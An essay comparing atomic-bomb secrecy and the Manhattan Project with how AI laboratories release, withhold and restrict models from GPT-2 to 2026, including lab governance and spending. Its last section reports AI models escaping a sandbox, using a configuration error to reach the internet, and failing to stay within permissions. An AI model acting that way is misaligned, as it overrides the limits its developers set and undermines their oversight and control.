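Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, many others could too, so holding the model back protected nobody. They also argued that defenders needed large language models, because these were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. Their reasoning resembles Joliot's in April 1939, when he thought the secret was already out, but the students had better evidence because they had tested the claim. Still, that a group can copy a model does not mean that a malicious one will bother to. Several groups had already copied GPT-2 and chosen not to release it, but their restraint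 was of no use once the students released their copy. Nothing in the arrangement could stop the students from doing so. *Pretrained AI Models* concludes more generally that self-regulation is inadequate because of the norms among people who make such models.

The students' data set outlasted their model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that the data set still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later.

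### What OpenAI learned

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size one 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so moving from the half-size model to the full one seemed to add little risk. But the Middlebury team had shown that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four extremist positions.

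MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. That may be right, but the lack of misuse is poor evidence that staging prevented any. By November, the students' copy had been public for about ten weeks without dramatic consequences, so GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

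The delay also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a case study by Newman, who notes that independent researchers cannot properly evaluate a model they do not have. Newman also mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who, within 24 hours of GPT-2's release, adapted it to write accurate scientific abstracts, and who could have done so months earlier had the model been available. Meanwhile, other developers had surpassed GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights that summer. OpenAI continued its staged release anyway because it wanted the field to have one complete example to learn from.

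### Withholding the method

By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models, and it handled its new one, GPT-4, in almost the opposite way from GPT-2. Customers could use the full model over the internet but learned little about how it worked. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names the general type of model and the broad kinds of training but withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, data set construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

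In 2019 OpenAI had stated the number of weights and described the source of the text well enough for two students to rebuild the data. The 2023 report left out this kind of information. OpenAI again made the decision alone, but this time set no date for reviewing it. It did commit to independent auditing, and said it planned to give technical details to additional third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against openness.

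Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a stronger tradition of publishing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had tightened its publishing rules. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

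The embargo applied to work the company considered strategic. The best-known paper of that kind is Google's 2017 paper introducing the Transformer, the design on which GPT-2 and GPT-4 are based. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

A six-month wait to publish is long for a young researcher. Breit's review in 1940 covered the whole American field, so while a physicist's paper waited, nobody else in the country could publish the same result. But a team at another company or a university can publish the same result first while a DeepMind employee's paper waits.

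### Restricting use in 2026

By 2026 the leading laboratories faced a more specific danger, because their models had become good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. The same ability helps defenders, who must find these flaws to repair them. The laboratories did not want to keep such models entirely to themselves, and mostly limited who could use them and for what.

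A company that restricts access to a model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send their requests over the internet. The company can check who the customers are, train the model to refuse certain tasks, run a second program that monitors for suspicious activity, and close accounts. It can also loosen or tighten these controls from one day to the next, whereas an editor cannot take back a printed article. If someone steals the weights, however, the company loses control over that copy.

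Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, gave its Claude Mythos Preview to a select group of technology firms under Project Glasswing, including Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* adds that some Google cloud customers could also use it. In July Google restricted a specialised model of its own, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Two Google managers told the press that the restriction would give defenders a head start while limiting wider misuse (Quartz, 2026).

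OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the general model but reserved its most advanced cyber functions, including the ability to discover and exploit previously unknown flaws. OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get these functions first, followed by defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

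Google went further at first with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. It withheld the whole model from the public and gave access only to organisations that had passed vetting for its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that access was limited to approved teams within these organisations, which could not share or resell it. The partners include governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the purpose is to let them build better defences before new threats arrive.

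Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers around the world about two weeks later. That head start was long enough to find and repair some urgent flaws, but probably not for a hospital to update all of its equipment.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced a stronger specialist model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. It was available at first only to customers in Daybreak Red, a programme for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) collects the press reports. OpenAI officials said the model had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A search of the core of the Linux operating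 system cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,300 each.

Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models and remove the safeguards. Their complaint is strongest if open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. If they are much worse, the limits keep something valuable from attackers, which may justify some inconvenience to defenders.

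### How much time withholding buys

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure this gap. It combines many benchmark results into one index and measures the time between the first model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. A year earlier, using other methods, it had estimated about a year. These are averages for general ability, so the lag in finding software vulnerabilities may well be different. Some open-weight developers may also prepare their models specially for benchmarks, which would make the real gap longer than the measured one.

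A closed rival can catch up even faster. Google announced Argon less than a month after Astra's release, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same score on its general index. Neither developer could have kept that level of general ability from the world by acting alone.

Costs fall more slowly than this. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that he could train a model of GPT-2's grade for about $73, using eight chips for three hours. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in 2019 at $43,000. That is a fall by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or a halving about every nine months, through cheaper computing and algorithmic progress together. If a model costs $C$ to train today and the cost halves every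 $h$ months, someone with a budget of $B$ has to wait

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{C}{B}$$

months. With $h = 9$, a model that costs $100 million would take about eight years to come within reach of the $50,000 that the Brown students' training run cost. The rate for GPT-2 may not carry over to much larger models, so this is only a rough guide.

The difference between eight years and three months exists because some companies train large models and give the weights away. People who want a strong model can get one once the least cautious developer with enough money has trained and released it, even if they can't afford to train their own. A laboratory that withholds its weights therefore delays access only until such a developer catches up, and it has little control over when that happens.

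### How many would have to agree now

In early 1939 an agreement between two groups could have delayed the neutron results. Turner's review of the fission literature cited nearly a hundred papers for the whole field. Machine learning is a much larger field. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them. The preprint server arXiv, where many machine-learning papers first appear, received more than 24,000 papers across all subjects in October 2024, and computer science had the largest share.

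The number of parties that would have to agree depends on the result, as it did for the physicists, and not on the size of the field. Anyone can try a new idea for training small models, so a pact on ideas would need the consent of tens of thousands of people. Very few organisations can train a model like Astra. The ones that restricted their cyber models in 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three is close to the number that Szilard had to deal with. The weak point of a pact among these three would be the group just behind them, which includes companies in several countries whose business or reputation depends on releasing weights. A pact would have to include them too, and keep adding members as the cost of each level of capability fell.

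A committee like Breit's would struggle even if everyone wanted one, because machine learning has no equivalent of the few journal editors he relied on. Authors can post a preprint, put code in a public repository or write a blog post, as the Brown students did, and others can usually read a paper before a conference reviews it. Reading everything would also take an enormous staff. NeurIPS alone used some 20,000 reviewers in 2025, and a sensitive finding would be unlikely to stay secret among that many people.

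The more serious problem is that a modern committee like Breit's would see thousands of harmless papers and miss many of the results it was looking for. In 1940 physicists still wrote up their important results and sent them to a journal. OpenAI never sent a journal the details of how it trained GPT-4, and DeepMind may hold back its most strategic papers for six months. The committee would need a right to look inside the companies, which scientists on a research council cannot give themselves.

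The companies do review their own papers, but for mixed reasons. Physicists in 1939 generally stood to lose by holding back a result, which made their concern for safety easier to believe. A company gains by hiding its methods from rivals, so it gives up nothing by saying it does this for safety, and outsiders have little reason to trust the claim.

Restrictions on use are somewhat more convincing, because a company makes money by selling use. Google lost some revenue each week that it did not let paying customers use Argon. But a company can also sell restricted access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of income, so a reputation for models so dangerous that only vetted customers may use them does not hurt business.

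The research a company withholds can also reveal its motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers said that the laboratory had held back papers showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Such results are of no use to an attacker, so safety is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers said that the laboratory had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, since such a paper might show people how to misuse those models.

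Perhaps the best test of whether a company is withholding results for safety is whether it will share them with competitors. Breit's committee did this routinely. A laboratory that hides a method only because it is dangerous loses little by showing it to a rival that would also keep it secret, but one protecting its lead loses a great deal. Anthropic did fairly well on this test by letting Google use Mythos Preview, though Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and it learns much less from using the model than it would from being shown how to train it.

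## The Manhattan Project and the government monopoly, 1942 to 1946

In 1940 American physicists censored their own papers on fission. Three years later the US Army controlled the whole uranium project, and by 1947 a federal agency owned all the fissile material in the country. The physicists themselves had asked the government to get involved. According to the Department of Energy's history, Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for warning Americans that Germany might build a bomb first.

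The warning took a long time to have much effect. George Pegram had telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939, and after meeting Fermi the Navy asked only to be kept informed. The economist Alexander Sachs brought Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that October, and it led to the Briggs committee. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's public account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, the committee's first report mentioned both atomic power and a bomb, and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million.

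One reason for the caution was that nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, instead calculated the amount for fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and got a pound or two. Their figure was too low, but it led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the question. In its July 1941 report, the committee estimated that 10 kilograms would give an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and was about four times as powerful. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times the British estimate.

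According to Ord, Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley what the report contained. Smyth gives Oliphant a smaller part. Smyth says Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist, saw a draft informally that summer. If so, Oliphant probably mattered most because he got prominent physicists to press for action. Ord also says the work was stuck in a badly run committee for three years, but by Smyth's dates Bush reorganised it after about two.

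### The Army takes over

In the autumn of 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. They agreed that only six people, none of them a nuclear physicist, would discuss policy: the president, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Bush had told Roosevelt that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon, and Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not. Ord relates that Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, partly to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton of Chicago. This excluded the physicists from policy discussions about a year before a general took charge of them.

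On 6 December 1941, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant told the section that had grown out of the Briggs committee that there would be an all-out effort. Nobody had formally consulted its members, but Smyth, one of them, had no doubt that most strongly favoured it. By May 1942 Conant counted five methods of making fissile material, three that separated uranium-235 and two that produced plutonium, and all seemed about equally likely to work. Taking all five to production would cost $500 million, but dropping any one might cause a serious delay, and he feared that Germany was already ahead.

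University contracts could not support construction on this scale, and Bush had always meant the Army to take over when construction began. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers formed the Manhattan District for the work, and on 17 September the secretary of war put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge of it. Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush, a general and an admiral. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush hoped this arrangement would give scientists better access to decisions. A committee of leading scientists continued to advise Groves and Bush, who usually followed its recommendations but did not have to. The Army took over the research contracts in May 1943, and the scientists' committee stopped meeting that September.

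### Why only a state could pay

Ord puts the cost of the American programme through August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Most of this comes from monthly figures in the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and Ord adds $76 million for converting the bombers and training their crews. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US GDP. The programme cost as much as nine days of the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a higher total of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but Ord's is easier to check because he says what he counted.

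In June 1944, contractors employed a little over 125,000 people on the Manhattan Project, about one in every 500 working Americans. Several thousand military personnel also worked on it. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Ord's figure of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists is much less certain, because the project never counted them and Ord got the estimate privately from the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

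| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 1% |

Research, including Los Alamos, took only 8% of the project's spending. That share understates how much the project depended on scientists, because the government had no way to produce more first-rate physicists before the war ended, even though it could pay for more factories.

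Most of the money went on separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which differ by so little that each step achieves almost nothing. In gaseous diffusion, the main American method, pumps push a gas, uranium hexafluoride, through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly faster. A molecule's average speed varies with the inverse square root of its mass, and the two kinds have masses of 349 and 352 units, so one stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most

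$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{352}{349}} \approx 1.0043$$

Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 to every 993 of uranium-238. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was 80% uranium-235, a ratio of 4 to 1, which is about 570 times higher. If diffusion did all the work, the number of stages $n$ would have to satisfy

$$\alpha^n \approx 570, \qquad n \approx \frac{\ln 570}{\ln 1.0043} \approx 1{,}480$$

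This is a minimum, and a plant that draws off useful amounts of product needs more. Construction made up 89% of the diffusion plant's cost, so the owner had to pay nearly all of it before getting any enriched uranium. The engineers eventually ran several methods in series, each at the enrichment level where it was most efficient.

No university had money on this scale. A large company might have been able to pay the $20 million estimated in the MAUD report, but probably not the $870 million or more that the uranium plants actually cost, and certainly not for several methods at once when some might fail. In wartime it would also have needed the government's permission to buy scarce materials, and Groves's project had the highest priority rating. Plutonium was cheaper because chemists could separate it, but it still required the reactors at Hanford and a much more difficult bomb design.

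However, the barrier depended partly on the method used. American engineers tried centrifuges and gave them up. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work using existing engineering techniques, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A government that relies on the size of the factories to keep others out can therefore lose its advantage through a fairly modest invention.

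### Compartments and patents

Groves controlled people mainly by limiting what they knew. In a memoir passage reprinted by Isegoria (2025), he says he made certain that each member of the project understood his own part, "that, and nothing more". Under this compartmentalisation, according to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Scientists rebelled, because solving a hard problem often depends on hearing about somebody else's. At Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where senior scientists could talk freely, but this was an exception, and what they said had to stay within the site.

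The secrecy also affected the written record. Smyth notes that documents from early 1942 often left out the importance of plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. Such omissions make it hard to hold anyone to account later for decisions that were not recorded.

Patents, which let their holders stop others from using an invention, were a less familiar means of control. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered that the project be controlled through patents as far as possible. According to the project's official history (Manhattan District, 1946), its lawyers wrote a clause into contracts that gave a government officer the sole power to decide who would own each invention, and they renegotiated older contracts that had let contractors keep the rights. By the end of 1946 they had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications, which the Patent Office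 kept secret.

The government feared that a scientist or contractor who owned a key invention might use it to influence policy, and Szilard tried to do so. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, he hoped to use his rights in the first reactors to gain more say in how Groves ran the project. Groves told him to sign the rights over or leave, and Szilard signed because he thought he could do even less from outside the project. A 2008 radio report carried by WVIA describes the quarrel as one about financial compensation, and Szilard may well have wanted both money and influence.

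The discoverers of plutonium were in a better position because they had done most of their basic work before they had a government contract. They and the University of California both claimed the patents, although only a couple of the university's regents knew what the patents covered. The dispute lasted a decade and ended with each inventor receiving $100,000 but no influence over the bomb.

### The Smyth Report and the spies

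Groves expected the scientists to return to their universities after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public report to define what they could discuss. Smyth's report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a fast chain reaction. Smyth acknowledged in his preface that secrecy had affected the report's detail and emphasis. Scientists could now repeat anything in the report, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed secrets that the report omitted.

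This line was difficult to draw exactly. Ord recounts that the first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor slows or stops. The censors removed it from the second printing. Soviet readers later compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

Soviet intelligence had well-placed sources on the Allied bomb work. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists learned of it. In March 1943 the Soviets learned, probably from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British programme, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and later supplied very detailed information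 on the implosion bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence received at 10,000 typed pages. Historians often suggest that the spies saved the Soviet programme one or two years, though nobody can know this for certain.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures. The few serious spies were mostly trusted people with legitimate access, and the Soviets found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on them than money. Compartmentalisation limited what most of them could see, but Fuchs worked at the one site where scientists had won the right to talk to each other. Groves could hardly have restricted those conversations without slowing the design of the bomb.

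Secrecy was more effective against Americans than against the Soviets. Harry Truman knew as a senator that a very large project existed, but he received a full account only after he became president in April 1945, two years after the Soviets had learned about plutonium. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once, but even with the stolen designs it had to build the factories, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

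### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

The U.S. Congress wrote the wartime monopoly into permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after a political fight in which many of the scientists lobbied for civilian control. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and a joint congressional committee oversaw them. A military liaison committee could object to the Commission's decisions to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the matter to the president.

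The Commission owned all fissile material in the United States and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers could borrow small amounts, but never enough for a weapon. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Companies could in principle get licences to use atomic energy, but not for activities that produced fissile material. This ruled out ordinary private power reactors, because any reactor containing uranium-238 makes plutonium.

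Congress also created a legal category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The category applied no matter who produced the information, so a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would have been restricted data. In 1940 Breit could only ask editors to send him papers, but the Commission could rely on criminal penalties. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to injure the country, a jury could recommend death. The FBI had to investigate people's character, associations and loyalty before they could have access to restricted data.

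The law also required the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas on which scientific progress depends. But all information in the field was secret until it was released, so researchers usually had to wait for an official to act before they could exchange it. Congress left one way out of the monopoly by providing that a later treaty or approved international agreement would override any conflicting part of the Act.

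The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fissile material inside them, which could be used to make a bomb. Wellerstein notes that a burst of declassification followed, in which the Commission released many old secret patents that seemed useful for peaceful purposes.

### Who answered for the bomb

The monopoly made it much clearer who was responsible. Unlike nuclear physics in 1939, the Manhattan Project was the kind of organised group that Peter French holds responsible. It had an owner, a commander and a president who could stop it. After 1946, voters also knew that the weapons programme existed and could hold the president to account for it.

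Individual members of the project were less responsible because they knew less and could do less. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, which put them in the position of Held's doorbell ringer. The senior scientists did know, and Held would expect them at least to organise, but Groves's rules made it difficult to talk to colleagues at other sites, and Bush had told them to leave policy alone.

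Ord thinks shutting the scientists out was a large mistake, since some of them thought harder about the weapon's long-term consequences than the politicians did. He suggests the government could have commissioned their advice without promising to follow it. It did so only in June 1945, when it asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that it could not, so scientists with more power might well have made the same decision about Hiroshima. Earlier advice, given while there was still time to consider alternatives, might have mattered more for relations with the Soviet Union.

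The money also created pressure to use the bomb. By Szilard's account, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb, and a few professors with a small grant would never have had to consider it.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the scientists' judgement. In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Compton, and further calculations convinced the group, including Teller, that it could not happen. They were right, but nobody outside the project could review the work, and everyone who did it wanted the bomb to succeed. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute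 nothing to the explosion of a new hydrogen bomb, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

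## Private laboratories and the state, 2023 to 2026

From 1942 the US government funded and directed nearly all American work on the bomb. Companies pay for most modern machine learning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, attributes over 90% of notable AI models to industry. A few organisations make the most capable models, and they increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their data sets and the number of weights.

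The Chinese state pays for a larger share of its country's AI work than the American state does. Quartz (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and reports that Chinese government funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms since 2000. That averages about $7 billion a year, which makes up only a small part of the difference in private investment.

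### Spending as a share of the economy

Four American companies do most of the building. Their capital spending, meaning money for lasting assets such as buildings and machines, goes mainly on chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' spending forecasts for the year.

| Company | 2026 forecast made in January ($ billion) | 2026 forecast made in October ($ billion) |
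|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–740 |

To turn this into a share of the economy one needs a figure for US GDP. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States will account for more than 80% of $800 billion in world AI investment, or about 2% of its GDP. That implies a GDP of roughly $640 billion / 0.02, or $32 trillion. The middle of the four companies' range is then

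$$\frac{730}{32{,}000} \approx 2.3\%$$

of GDP. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% in 1944, so the four companies' share is nearly six times as large. TS Lombard's own 2% gives a ratio of five. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, counts $500 billion of AI infrastructure, or 1.6% of GDP, which gives four. Even Meta, the smallest spender of the four, plans to spend about 0.44% of GDP, slightly more than the whole bomb project took in its most expensive year.

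These figures measure different things. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, many of the data centres serve business customers unconnected with frontier models, and some of the buildings are outside the United States. But capital spending leaves out wages and electricity, and other companies are building too. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. The Manhattan Project's figure includes research, operating materials and government overhead as well as the factories.

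The companies also expect to get their money back. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, whereas the Manhattan Project had no product to sell. The economy of 1944 was also already at war, so the government could direct labour and materials to the bomb. Tunguz puts spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP that year, of which the bomb took only about a hundredth. The comparison still shows that the cost of a very large technical project no longer keeps private owners out, as it did in 1942.

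Investors have begun to worry about the cost. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results at the end of October. They spent $207 billion in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more cash than their businesses brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta $95 billion.

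If investors refused to provide this money, they could slow AI development more than any scientist has. But they are judging whether the spending will earn enough. At least until someone sued, they would have no reason to hold back from funding a model that was very profitable but dangerous to outsiders.

### Who commands the laboratories

The people who fund a laboratory often have little say in how it uses the money. Anthropic set out its own arrangements on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of share.

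| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

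The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's public shareholders will have no voice. They will have votes, but the founders can outvote everyone else combined. The Trust is supposed to be an independent check, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. However, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

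The founders therefore have roughly the power that Szilard tried to get from Groves by holding on to his reactor patents. Founders also hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This protects directors who give up some profit for safety. It does much less to force them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike the balance, and not members of the public who think Anthropic is endangering humanity.

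The company's financial obligations also narrow the founders' choices. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on compute. It had $131 billion on hand, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the compute alone would take almost twelve years of revenue, so the plan only works if sales keep growing very fast. James Byrnes worried in 1945 about what Congress would say if two billion dollars produced nothing. Anthropic has made a much larger bet, and it has to keep producing better models to pay for it.

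### The limits of restraint by one company

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the company's safety precautions to what its models could do. Anthropic promised at the time that if a planned model needed precautions the company did not yet have in place, it would pause training until it had them.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead it promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

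The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because its customers and staff go to rivals and the least careful developers set the pace. Joliot gave Szilard a similar answer in 1939, saying that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than it was for Joliot, because his group was one of only two making the crucial measurements.

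But a promise that applies only to a company in the lead gives little protection in a close race. Suppose a company is $L$ months ahead of its nearest rival and needs $d$ months to put a precaution in place. It can do so and stay ahead only if

$$d < L$$

Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's general score in less than a month. With leads that short, a company can take only precautions that last a few weeks without falling behind. Any of these companies would lose its place if it took on work that takes a year, such as finding out how a model arrives at its decisions.

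Anthropic's prospectus gives investors little reason to expect the company to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz reads its central business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. This is plausible, since companies write prospectuses for people buying shares and can get into legal trouble by promising them too much. If he is right, outsiders cannot tell from the document how much the founders would give up.

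### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first case came to light on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment where developers run models they do not fully trust. Axios reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

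The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Google announced Argon on 30 September, during the pause.

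Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Between the two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

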